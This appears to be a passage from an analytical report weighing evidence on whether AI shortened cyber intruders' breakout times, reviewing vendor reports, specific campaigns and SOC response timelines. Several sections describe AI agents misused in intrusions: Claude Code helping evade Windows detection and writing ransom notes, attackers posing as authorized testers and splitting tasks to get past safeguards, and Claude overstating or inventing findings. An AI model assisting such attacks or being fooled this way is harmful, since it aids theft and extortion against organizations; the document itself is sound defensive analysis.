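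Faster entry can still affect breakout time indirectly. An attacker who used AI to study the target thoroughly beforehand may already know which machine to go to next. But an attacker who gets in quickly through a newly announced flaw may know almost nothing about the network, and would then need longer to break out.

Attacking more targets at once has even less to do with breakout time. If a criminal needs an hour to break out of each of 30 networks, the average is an hour whether the attacks happen one after another or all at once. The number of victims per day goes up, but each SOC still has an hour. The average would rise if 30 agents had to queue for one person's approval.

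Only faster movement after initial access shortens breakout time directly. Medairy also claims that AI speeds up this movement, telling CyberScoop that an adversary who gets past the perimeter will be "moving at machine speed". The best-known cases contain much better evidence for the other two effects.

### HexStrike and the thousands of Citrix devices

According to CyberScoop's account of Booz Allen's report, the HexStrike tool exploited "thousands" of Citrix NetScaler products in less than ten minutes using a single critical flaw. These devices are exposed to the internet because companies use them to manage traffic and remote logins. Kiteworks puts the number of exploited systems at more than 8,000.

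The claim comes from Check Point's article on HexStrike. Citrix had disclosed three NetScaler flaws on 26 August 2025, and over the next 12 hours Check Point saw people on underground forums discussing how to use HexStrike against them. One post, in Russian, claimed success. Other users listed devices they had scanned and offered them for sale. Check Point's caption describes the devices as "seemingly vulnerable".

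Check Point's article contains both halves of the later claim, but in separate statements. Check Point reports that threat actors "claim to reduce the exploitation time from days to under 10 minutes", and later says that work which might take a person days or weeks "can now be initiated in under 10 minutes". The figure of thousands comes from a different bullet point, about agents that scan thousands of internet addresses at once. Scanning an address only shows whether a device is there and perhaps whether it has the flaw. Check Point gives no count of devices that HexStrike broke into and doesn't describe examining one.

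The 8,000 figure probably came from another source. Toulas (2025), in *Hackers use new HexStrike-AI tool to rapidly exploit n-day flaws*, cites data from the ShadowServer Foundation, which scans the internet for insecure systems. Nearly 8,000 devices were still vulnerable to the most serious of the three flaws on 2 September, down from about 28,000. If Kiteworks' number came from this data, someone reported a count of unpatched devices as a count of exploited devices. The same data suggest that owners fixed or disconnected some 20,000 devices within about a week of the disclosure.

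Attackers did exploit the most serious flaw. Check Point says they were already leaving malicious programs on compromised NetScaler devices, but it doesn't show that HexStrike was responsible. TechRadar's *New AI-powered HexStrike tool is being used to target multiple Citrix security flaws* nonetheless states the use as fact in its title, though its summary says only that researchers are seeing "chatter". A month later, Adkins and colleagues wrote that Check Point had reported on hackers using HexStrike to create autonomous agents. Six months after the forum posts, Booz Allen's timeline listed the claim as an incident.

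There is therefore no good evidence that HexStrike exploited thousands of devices in ten minutes. People who hoped to sell access had a reason to exaggerate, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks. The tool does exist, and its design would plausibly speed up scanning and break-ins.

### An agent that could not get in

Unit 42 had a much better view of an AI-run attack in 2026 because the attacker's own agent exposed it. The attacker, based in Zhuhai, China, used the Chinese model DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, an open-source framework, and sent it instructions over Telegram. In response to one command, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory. This put the attacker's scripts, target lists, passwords for AI services and session logs on the open internet, where Unit 42 found them.

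The logs include a session from 7 May 2026 that fits the orchestration model closely. Unit 42 recovered no human input after the initial task. The agent first chose a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, downloaded public exploit code and found 84 installations. Only one looked vulnerable, and its settings blocked the attack. After noting that it was stuck, the agent compared ten product families by how widely organizations used them, read recently published exploits, and chose n8n, a popular tool for automating office work.

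A search returned 25,209 n8n installations in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a web form that anyone could fill in without logging in, but all the forms the agent found required a login. The agent then scanned more than 50 other targets and found no open form. The recovered session ends there, with no successful break-in.

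The same attacker had more success working by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that the attacker manually took data from three organizations through a Citrix flaw and ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming tool. The attacker tried more than 460 targets across both methods. There may have been other victims, because the attacker had deleted a file listing one batch of targets.

AI may also have contributed to the manual campaigns that succeeded. The attacker had set up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the directories used for developing exploits, and Unit 42 found it notable that these directories matched the successful campaigns. The chat logs are missing, so nobody can say whether Codex helped. If it did, the manual work was amplification, and the attacker got in through amplification but not through orchestration. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that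 broke its policies, and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the attacker.

Unit 42 draws a more alarming lesson than the outcome suggests. It argues that the agent narrowly failed, since weaker settings on the targets would have let it in. That is fair, but ordinary settings also stop many human attackers. Unit 42 also says the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". The agent probed about 40 addresses in the n8n search. Even 200 hours would come to five hours for each address, and a competent person can check a program's version number in seconds. Reading up on ten product families would take longer, but surely not weeks. All the time the agent saved came before initial access, and it was probably far less than Unit 42 claims.

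### One operator and many victims

There is stronger evidence that AI lets a small group attack more victims. Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and extort its owners. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

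Claude Code took part in almost every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped to collect passwords during live intrusions, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. When Windows' built-in protection detected an early version, Claude suggested other ways to hide the programs. It also used stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal had given Claude a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorized security testing.

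Anthropic gives no percentage for Claude's share of the work. It says Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, but its November account of a later campaign describes the people in the August case as "very much in the loop", directing operations. The case is therefore closer to amplification. The instruction file, attack summaries and ransom notes that Anthropic prints are simulated examples, so outsiders can't check what the criminal asked for or how often Claude got something wrong. Anthropic also gives no times for individual intrusions, and a rate of 17 victims in a month is possible whether breakout takes five minutes or five days.

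AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a larger campaign by a less capable attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. The attacker looked for devices whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on accounts protected only by a password. AWS saw no exploitation of any FortiGate flaw.

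AI helped mostly with the steps after guessing passwords on exposed devices, which criminals were doing long before language models existed. A firewall's configuration file can contain users' passwords and a plan of the network behind it, and the attacker had AI-written scripts to decrypt and sort hundreds of these files. Other scripts mapped the victims' networks. AWS judged that an AI had written much of the code because comments merely repeated function names and a lot of effort had gone into formatting.

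The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. In one instance, the attacker gave one of them the entire layout of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach machines the attacker had not yet been able to access. This is one of the most direct public examples of AI helping with lateral movement. AWS doesn't report whether the plan worked or how long the attacker took.

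The attacker generally did badly against difficult targets. They took complete password databases from several organizations, but the attacker's own notes record repeated failures against patched services and closed ports. The AI produced technically accurate commands, but when a network differed from the plan, the attacker couldn't adapt them and moved on to an easier victim. AWS concludes that AI made the attacker more efficient and able to work at a larger scale, but didn't give them deeper skill.

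AWS's evidence is fairly strong, because the attacker left plans, victims' data and source code on a public server. AWS also published two internet addresses that defenders could search for in their records. AWS can't directly show what the attacker would have managed without AI. Its statement that the campaign would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team is an expert judgment, which is reasonable given the amount of custom software.

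How much AI shortened the breakouts depends on when breakout time is measured from. It may be days if measured from the attacker's login to the firewall, while the attacker sorts through other victims' files, but it could be minutes if measured from the attacker's later sign-in to the internal network with a stolen password. AI-written scripts would shorten the first interval considerably but might not affect the second.

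### Faster movement inside the network

Booz Allen and others most often cite the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it considers Chinese state-sponsored, using Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

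The attackers built a framework around Claude that divided an intrusion into small tasks, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave each to a separate instance of the model. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and no single task revealed the purpose of the operation. The tools were mostly standard open-source programs. The framework tracked progress and passed results along, so Claude could resume an operation days later without a person having to work out where it had stopped.

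Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, pace and pattern of requests. This estimate excludes choosing the targets and building the framework, which people did. If it largely reflects the number of requests, a model that tries a password on 500 machines will have a very large share of the work even if a person made the one decision that mattered. A 90% share of the work also doesn't mean a 90% saving in time. Booz Allen's later page *AI-Driven Cybersecurity* says that some AI-enabled systems perform "up to 90 percent of the offensive workflow", which resembles the top of Anthropic's range but omits the word "tactical".

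Anthropic's report gives times for two worked examples. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, developing an exploit, breaking in and exploring, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was small, but Claude's work was not especially fast. Neither example gives a breakout time. Most of the work in the first came before initial access, and the database work in the second may have started well after the first lateral movement.

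Claude made several requests per second at its peak. ThreatDown's *AI-orchestrated cyberattacks* wrongly gives the rate as thousands per second, apparently by merging Anthropic's "thousands of requests" with its "multiple operations per second". Even the correct rate is far faster than a person could type. But a stage can still take a long time if it needs many requests. At two requests per second, a model that needs 7,200 requests to find one usable password takes an hour.

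According to Anthropic, human operators approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the final choice of data to take. The approval for lateral movement falls between initial access and breakout, so the time Claude spent waiting for it counted toward breakout time. Elsewhere in its report, Anthropic says that people reviewed the stolen credentials and that only access to particularly sensitive systems needed their authorization. If so, some lateral movement may have happened without a wait.

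Claude's errors also slowed the attackers. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* notes the irony that attackers may now have the same problems trusting AI as defenders do. A false password wastes a few seconds if the agent tests it immediately, and perhaps an hour if the agent builds a plan on it.

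Some criticism concerns how Anthropic and others describe the campaign. Splunk's *Anthropic Report Contrasts AI Fears to New AI Efficiencies* calls it "structured human intent, wrapped in automation" and rejects the idea that an AI independently decided to break into anything. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier*, which includes its Cyber Weapon Index, instead describes the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI". Anthropic's account of the approvals fits Splunk's description better.

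A more serious weakness is that outsiders can check little of the account. Unlike AWS, Anthropic published no internet addresses or other technical traces that investigators could look for, and it did not name the victims. It acknowledges that it could see only how the attackers used Claude. It also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies should use AI for defense. The account is still plausible, and a company has little to gain from inventing a crime committed with its own product. But the 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on records that only it holds.

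Unit 42 later investigated an intrusion that gives better evidence about speed inside a network. Its report, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, describes a ransomware attack in which a person set the goals and AI agents did most of the work. eSecurity Planet covered the report on 8 September in *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026). The attacker got in through a public connection point for software. Agents then mapped the internal services, searched the company's source code for passwords, and used what they found to take over the system that stored its most important credentials. From there the attacker reached the company's cloud accounts and used the company's own AI services to support further attacks. A rule that protected the company's code from unapproved changes stopped the attacker from planting backdoors in it.

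All this took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human operators would have needed about two weeks. The attack was at least eight times as fast if that means ten eight-hour working days, and nearly 34 times as fast if it means two weeks around the clock. Unit 42 doesn't say which it means or how it reached the estimate. The attacker used more than 50 known techniques and no new zero-day, and Unit 42 attributes the gain to agents that read each tool's output and quickly took the next step. The agents carried out most of the loop described at the beginning of this section without a person.

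The attacker said during the ransom negotiations that agents did the work, but may have exaggerated to seem more threatening. Unit 42 also found independent evidence, including parallel calls to several AI models and files that the agents had used to pass information to one another. This makes the case a fairly persuasive example of AI speeding up movement through a network.

Unit 42 gives the length of the entire attack but doesn't say when the attacker first reached a second system, so its figure isn't a breakout time. Agents probably saved the most time where there was a lot to read, as in the company's source code, and perhaps very little on a first move to another system that any competent intruder could make in a few minutes. A tenfold saving over the whole attack could therefore include a breakout that was barely faster than usual.

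Standard incident records would not easily show whether AI sped up an intrusion. Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. Every observation fitted an existing category, but the catalogue had no entries for the behavior that distinguished the most dangerous attackers, such as an AI agent choosing its next step in real time. An investigator who lists only the techniques will produce much the same list for a slow human intrusion and a fast automated one.

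### Controlled tests

None of these cases compares the same intrusion carried out with and without AI. A controlled test could do so, but it would have to time the intrusion itself. Medairy and Turner start their sequence with 13 ways to attack found in 26 seconds, a result from work at MIT and the University of Naples. These are exploit chains, series of weaknesses that an attacker could use one after another to reach a goal. The rate of one chain every two seconds measures only how quickly the system found them. An intruder would still have to follow one of the chains, wait for each machine to respond, and recover when a step failed.

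The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model on simulated networks, which is closer to the problem an intruder faces. To find out whether the model shortens breakout time, the testers would need to record when it first reached a second machine and how long a skilled person with ordinary tools took to do the same on the same network. A model could easily finish more of an attack without reaching the second machine sooner, or the reverse.

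## Whether AI caused the fall in breakout time

Booz Allen and CrowdStrike both connect the fall in breakout time with AI, but more firmly in some places than in others. In its press release, Booz Allen says that AI is widening the speed gap, and gives the average of under 30 minutes in the next sentence. Its summary page offers to explain how AI "is compressing cyberattack timelines". Readers will naturally conclude that AI brought the average down, but Booz Allen does not say so directly.

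CrowdStrike comes closer to claiming that AI caused the fall. According to its February announcement, the average breakout time fell to 29 minutes "as AI accelerated attacks", where "as" could mean *because* or *while*. In the foreword to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), the chief executive credits AI with speeding up phishing and reconnaissance and so shortening the time from initial access to impact. This is clearly a causal claim, but it concerns a longer interval than breakout time, since the impact (usually theft or encryption) tends to come well after the breakout.

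The analysts' part of the same report is more restrained. It doesn't mention AI on the page about breakout time or include any breakout times in the chapter on AI.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether AI shortened breakout times, an analyst would need times for comparable intrusions with and without AI. Following the same attacker groups over time would be better than only comparing groups that use AI with groups that don't, because the groups quickest to adopt new tools may have been fast already. If one group's average fell from 60 minutes to 30 after it adopted AI, while a similar group without AI went from 60 to 40, AI would plausibly account for ten minutes of the first group's 30-minute fall.

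CrowdStrike may well have the records to test this. It observed 198 intrusions in 2025 by PUNK SPIDER, a ransomware group that used AI-written scripts, and the growth rate it gives for the group implies about 85 in 2024. But it would be hard to tell which intrusions AI helped with. A script sometimes shows signs that AI wrote it, but if an intruder asks a chatbot where to go next, the victim's machines have no record of the question.

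CrowdStrike's chapters on breakout time and AI, Booz Allen's public summaries, and the accounts by Mandiant and Unit 42 discussed below contain no such comparison. Unit 42's estimate that people would have needed two weeks for a ten-hour attack comes closest, but it covers one case and rests on judgment. Medairy and Turner describe a test in which Booz Allen's simulated AI attacker took over an entire domain in six minutes. They compare this with a SOC's response time rather than with a human attacker's time on the same network, so the test doesn't show how much time the AI saved. By August 2026, Booz Allen had found that a leading model could carry out a complete attack on a real network by itself, but that finding can't explain an average from 2025.

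### The case for AI

The timing gives the AI explanation some support. CrowdStrike puts average eCrime breakout time at 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The 2025 fall was the largest in percentage terms, at 40%, and it came in the year investigators caught criminals using AI agents. In minutes, though, the average fell further in 2023 (by 22) than in 2025 (by 19).

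CrowdStrike reports that the criminal group PUNK SPIDER used scripts written by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from the databases of Veeam, a common backup product. The group probably used DeepSeek to write other scripts, which shut down database services and destroyed evidence. A second criminal group, ODYSSEY SPIDER, also ran AI-written scripts inside victims' networks. CrowdStrike thinks such scripts can make a group considerably more capable without changing its basic methods, and that moderately resourced groups like PUNK SPIDER benefit most.

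These scripts would do little to shorten breakout time. A company's backup server is rarely the first machine an intruder reaches, so PUNK SPIDER has usually broken out by the time it runs the Gemini script, and destroying evidence comes even later.

A case from August 2025 fits better. Someone published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The code in them used victims' AI assistants to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. The theft happened on the first machine, and the stolen credentials could have given the attacker access to a second. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the code, but it doesn't report how quickly anyone moved to another machine.

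CrowdStrike's best-known example of a state group using AI is weaker evidence. FANCY BEAR, a Russian group, deployed malware called LAMEHUG that asked a language model for commands to collect documents and information about the victim's computer. CrowdStrike found it no more effective than ordinary malware and judged that the group was experimenting. Because this was a state operation, it also wouldn't count toward the average eCrime breakout time.

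The better argument that AI caused the fall, which doesn't depend on any of these scripts, is that a language model shortens the time intruders spend reading and deciding before their first lateral movement. If this mainly helps groups of middling skill, it speeds up the slower intrusions, which affect the mean most. A modest change in how these groups work could take several minutes off the average. AI could plausibly have lowered the average to 29 minutes this way, but nobody has measured the effect.

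AI agents are a less likely cause of the fall in breakout time. CrowdStrike found that some attackers had run operations through Claude Code with very little supervision, but that attackers had evidently not adopted such methods at scale. According to SiliconANGLE, CrowdStrike's count of intrusions in its yearly threat-hunting report excluded automated attacks until the 2026 edition. CrowdStrike has not said publicly whether its average breakout time comes from the same kind of cases. If it does, the average would leave out the intrusions that AI ran most completely.

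### A fall that began before chatbots

Breakout times were already falling when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The average eCrime breakout time fell from 9 hours 42 minutes in 2018 to 98 minutes in 2021, or about 45% a year, which is steeper than the 40% fall in 2025. The 45% rate is approximate because CrowdStrike's customers and its definition of breakout time changed, though the new definition should, if anything, have made the fall look smaller.

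Agents came later still, with Anthropic reporting the Claude Code extortion case in August 2025. The average breakout time for 2024 had already fallen to 48 minutes, so agents contributed little or nothing to that fall and could have affected only part of 2025. Something else was making criminals faster, and there is no reason to think it stopped when AI arrived.

### Logging in with real accounts

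One possible cause of the fall is attackers' move from malware to stolen passwords. The malware-free share of CrowdStrike's detections rose from 51% in 2020 to 82% in 2025. In *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*, Palmer (2026) quotes Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, as saying that these attacks are fast because an intruder who has logged in as a legitimate user meets very little resistance. The account may already have the access that an intruder in 2017 would have spent an hour trying to gain.

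CrowdStrike illustrates the speed of modern attacks with a four-minute theft, but its account of the attack doesn't mention AI. CHATTY SPIDER, a group that deceives its victims by telephone, persuaded an employee of a US law firm to give it access to a workstation through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help tool. The group downloaded an ordinary file-transfer program, and when the firewall blocked it, the group opened Google Drive ten seconds later. CrowdStrike says its threat hunters detected the intruders before they had finished copying the data.

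But malware-free intrusion doesn't explain the timing of the fall very well. The malware-free share rose by nine percentage points between 2021 and 2022, when average breakout time fell by 14%. In 2025 the share rose by only three points, from 79% to 82%, but breakout time fell by 40%.

A shift of three points is simply too small. The calculation below treats CrowdStrike's shares of detections as if they were shares of breakouts:

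1. The mean in 2024 was 48 minutes, and 21% of cases involved malware.
2. Those cases can have averaged at most about 229 minutes, and only if every malware-free breakout was instantaneous.
3. Turning another 3% of cases from 229-minute breakouts into instantaneous ones would lower the mean by about 7 minutes.

Breakout time actually fell by 19 minutes in 2025. If we assume, more realistically, that malware-free breakouts are twice as fast as the others, the shift toward them would save only about one minute. Stolen accounts can therefore explain most of the fall only if the intruders who used them also became faster. That could have happened as more companies put all their applications behind a single login.

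It could also have happened because of AI. A criminal might use a language model to write the fake email that captures a password, and the resulting intrusion would still be malware-free, so the 82% may include intrusions that used AI. But CrowdStrike describes the intrusions that are replacing malware as human-driven, with a person working directly in the victim's systems. This fits a criminal who consults a chatbot better than an AI agent working alone.

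### Criminal groups working together

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* reports a much larger change in the hand-off time between criminal groups (Kutscher, 2026). The median fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's preferred malware, or a hidden connection for it, during the initial infection, so the second group has what it needs when it arrives.

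SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) adds that Mandiant sees this as a "closer collaboration" between the groups. The first group often delivers the malware automatically, whereas it might once have advertised its access on a criminal forum and waited for a buyer. None of this requires AI, since a fixed script could install two programs instead of one.

The 22 seconds cover only the handoff of access, and the second group may start working at the keyboard much later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which the second group's hands-on activity began about 70 minutes after the first group infected a machine. The second group then destroyed the victim's backups and deployed ransomware.

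Help Net Security also reports that Mandiant saw hand-offs in 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. If 4% of breakouts in 2022 included an eight-hour wait for the second group, those waits added about 19 minutes to the average breakout time. In 2025, such waits would have added almost nothing. The average eCrime breakout time fell by 55 minutes between those years, so faster hand-offs could account for roughly a third of the fall.

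This is a generous estimate. It assumes that the breakout clock starts with the first group and keeps running until the second takes over, and it applies Mandiant's percentages to CrowdStrike's cases. On the other hand, Mandiant's investigations include a lot of espionage. Kutscher says that in ransomware cases alone, intruders came in through an earlier compromise 30% of the time in 2025, up from 15% in 2024.

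### What the 89% figure counts

CrowdStrike put an 89% surge in "AI-enabled attacks" at the top of its February announcement. The full report instead gives an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", meaning groups that use AI, whether or not they used it in a particular attack.

In CrowdStrike's chart of AI threats, PUNK SPIDER appears to have an increase of 134%, which is the same figure the report gives elsewhere for the increase in all the group's intrusions. CrowdStrike therefore seems to have counted every PUNK SPIDER intrusion, though it never claims to have found AI-written scripts in all 198 intrusions. By this method, a group that carried out 100 attacks one year and 189 the next would show an 89% increase even if it had used AI in five attacks each year.

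Busy groups are also more likely to be on the list, because an investigator has many more chances to find an AI-written script in 198 intrusions than in five. If CrowdStrike is more likely to discover AI use in groups whose activity is growing, attacks by "AI-enabled" groups will rise quickly even if AI does nothing to increase them.

Journalists have mostly repeated the stronger version. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* opens by saying that the number of AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled, and only then gives CrowdStrike's own wording. In August, CyberScoop reported an 89% rise in "AI-enabled malicious activity". The wording of CrowdStrike's announcement made this mistake easy to make, and the announcement also misstated another number. The full report gives a 42% increase in zero-days that attackers exploited before public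 disclosure, but the announcement gives 42% as the share of all vulnerabilities exploited before disclosure.

Even when stated correctly, the 89% figure refers to the number of attacks, and a group can attack twice as many victims without breaking out any faster.

### What incident responders found

Mandiant and Unit 42 investigate breaches, so they are better placed than most to judge how much AI mattered, but neither gives the percentage of its 2025 cases that involved AI. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, writes that the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that in its experience the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures. Mandiant bases this judgment on more than 500,000 hours of investigations.

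Mandiant's judgment is mainly about why intruders succeed, however, while breakout time depends on how fast they work. An intruder may get in because a company left a server unpatched, and still use a chatbot to find the next machine sooner. Kutscher also writes that attackers are using AI to accelerate their operations. Mandiant's findings are strong evidence that AI is not the main cause of breaches, but weaker evidence that it is not making them faster.

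Unit 42 is less consistent. Its article about attacks shrinking from days to hours attributes the change to AI, but in the same article Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, describes AI-enabled campaigns as nascent and without major impact so far. Piazza thinks hype makes them look more common than they are. Piazza's colleague Richard Emerson sees a larger role for AI and cites a ransomware case in which an agent worked on the extortion from beginning to end, though not fully autonomously.

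Campaigns that were still in their early stages seem unlikely to have cut attack times across hundreds of cases in the previous year. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* nevertheless says without qualification that AI caused the fall from 285 to 72 minutes.

### The MIT working paper

A much bolder claim about AI and crime was discredited in 2025 because it also confused attackers who use AI with attacks that use it. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware events, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. In their executive summary, they restated this as AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

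The authors reached the figure of 2,272 events by adding up all the attacks they list for eight groups, including 815 by LockBit. They had not examined which of those attacks involved AI.

The total of 2,811 events also matches the number of 2024 attacks that a later table lists for ten groups, the same eight plus Play and Medusa. The 80% therefore appears to be a share of those ten groups' attacks, not of all ransomware attacks. Under that table's heading, all ten groups count as "AI associated", so the share would be 100% by the authors' own method.

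Siegel and colleagues had little evidence that most of the groups used AI at all. For several, including LockBit, they cited advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that none of these advisories mention AI. For Akira, they cited a web page predicting that the group would use AI in 2025. They had a more relevant source for FunkSec, an analysis by Check Point, but FunkSec accounted for 74 attacks, under 3% of the total. They also described WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as AI-powered.

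The paper is dated April 2025, and its headline figure circulated for months. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic rested on comprehensive real-world data. Security researchers began criticizing the paper in late October. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense, and Marcus Hutchins, who writes the MalwareTech blog, mocked the methods.

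MIT then withdrew the paper. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, MIT removed it from its website and announced that a revised version was being prepared. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* agrees, but both articles cite the news site The Register, so they are not independent confirmations.

Beaumont argued that companies responding to incidents keep finding the same causes, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices. Mandiant's 2025 figures largely support this, since exploited software flaws were the most common way in, at 32% of intrusions. But Beaumont went too far in adding that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". CrowdStrike has since identified two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, whose encryption contains flaws specific to templates generated by WormGPT, an AI model without the usual safeguards.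 The share of ransomware attacks that involve AI is unknown, and the fact that the 80% estimate is unreliable doesn't mean the share is zero.

### How much AI probably contributed

AI probably contributed to the fall in breakout time in 2025. Criminals were using it inside victims' networks, and it saves time on work that intruders do before they break out. It was almost certainly not the sole cause, because average breakout time had already been falling for years, and at least two other changes, the use of real accounts and faster hand-offs, also tend to shorten it.

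The size of the effect is much harder to judge. One rough approach is to extend an earlier trend in the eCrime average to 2025 and see how much of the fall the trend doesn't explain.

| Assumed trend | Expected average in 2025 | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentage a year as in 2018–2021, applied from 2024 | 27 min | Nothing |
| Same number of minutes a year as in 2021–2024 | 31 min | 2 min |
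| Same percentage a year as in 2021–2024 | 38 min | 9 min |
| Same percentage a year as in 2021–2022, applied from 2022 | 53 min | 24 min |

The last row is the most favorable to AI, because it allows for chatbots having sped up criminals from 2023 onward, but it rests on the change in a single year. In every row, the remaining fall has to be divided among AI, the other explanations, and any change in which intrusions CrowdStrike saw. AI seems more likely to have cut breakout time by a few minutes than by 20, but the public figures don't rule out either.

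Booz Allen could therefore defend the claim that AI helped shorten breakout times in 2025, but it has not shown that the average would have stayed above 30 minutes without AI.

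## Why defenders respond more slowly than attackers move

Booz Allen's argument treats two races between attackers and defenders as one. In the containment race, the SOC usually has minutes to cut off an intruder before the breakout. In the patching race, an organization tries to fix a flaw before anyone uses it to get in, and the fix usually takes days or weeks. ExecutiveBiz's account of the March report and Booz Allen's slides both present the two races side by side.

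A company can patch quickly and still contain intrusions too slowly, or the reverse. Perfect patching doesn't stop a criminal who logs in with a stolen password, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) lists exploited flaws as the way in for only 32% of intrusions. A SOC that isolates a hacked server within five minutes still hasn't fixed the flaw, so the attacker can return through it when the server goes back online or use it on a neighboring server.

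### Containment against breakout

The SOC's response time is the sum of four delays:

response time = detection + triage + decision + containment

Detection lasts from initial access until security software raises an alert. Triage here includes the alert's wait in the queue and the investigation that confirms it is real. Someone then has to decide how to respond, and a person or a program has to carry out the response. Booz Allen calls this kind of defense linear. Each step waits for the one before, so speeding up one step doesn't shorten the others.

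The SOC keeps an intruder to one machine if it responds before that intruder breaks out. Beating the average breakout time matters much less. In the earlier example, five breakouts took 1, 4, 10, 20 and 110 minutes, an average of 29. A SOC that responds in 15 minutes is almost twice as fast as the average, but it stops only two of the five. Cutting the response time from 60 minutes to 30 would stop no additional intruders, while cutting it from 15 to 9 would stop one more. A security manager who knows only the average can't tell which of these improvements is worth paying for.

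Response times vary too. A SOC that takes 5 minutes in half its cases and 55 in the other half averages 30 minutes. Against the same five intruders, it would stop three when it responds in 5 minutes and one when it responds in 55, or two on average. A SOC that always took 30 minutes would stop only one.

The timing of slow responses also matters. Sophos (2026), a security company that investigates intrusions, found that criminals deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours. If breakouts followed the same pattern and the SOC needed 55 minutes whenever the office was closed, it would stop about a quarter of the intruders instead of 40%. The 88% is less striking than it looks, because 76% of all hours fall outside a 40-hour working week. Even attackers who struck at random times would mostly arrive when few people were on duty.

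### The 1-10-60 rule

The targets Alperovitch gave in 2018 allowed one minute to detect an intruder, 10 to investigate and 60 to eject them. CrowdStrike calls this the 1-10-60 rule. The average breakout time in 2017 was nearly two hours, so a team that met the targets had time to spare.

The rule was already too slow against fast attackers in 2018, when Russian state groups had an average breakout time of under 19 minutes. Shrinking all three targets in proportion to the fall in average breakout time between 2017 and 2025 gives about 15 seconds, two and a half minutes and 15 minutes. A team that met these shorter targets would still stop only two of the five intruders in the example, because the targets are based on an average and the other three intruders move too fast for them.

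The one-minute target for detection has held up best. Software can raise an alert within seconds when activity matches what it is built to detect, and most of the delay comes after the alert.

### Booz Allen's 45 minutes

The most detailed account of that delay comes from Booz Allen's own testing. Medairy and Turner report that a traditional SOC took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval, while an automated attacker needed six minutes to take over the whole domain. Booz Allen's product page, *Emulate the AI-powered adversary to assess critical security gaps with Vellox Striker*, sets out the SOC's timeline.

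| SOC step | Time since the attack began | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises the first alert | 0:30 | 0:30 |
| Alert enters the SOC's queue | 2:00 | 1:30 |
| Analyst picks up the alert | 5:00 | 3:00 |
| Analyst begins to investigate | 10:00 | 5:00 |
| Analyst works out the scope | 20:00 | 10:00 |
| Analyst asks to isolate the machines | 30:00 | 10:00 |
| Incident commander approves | 45:00 | 15:00 |

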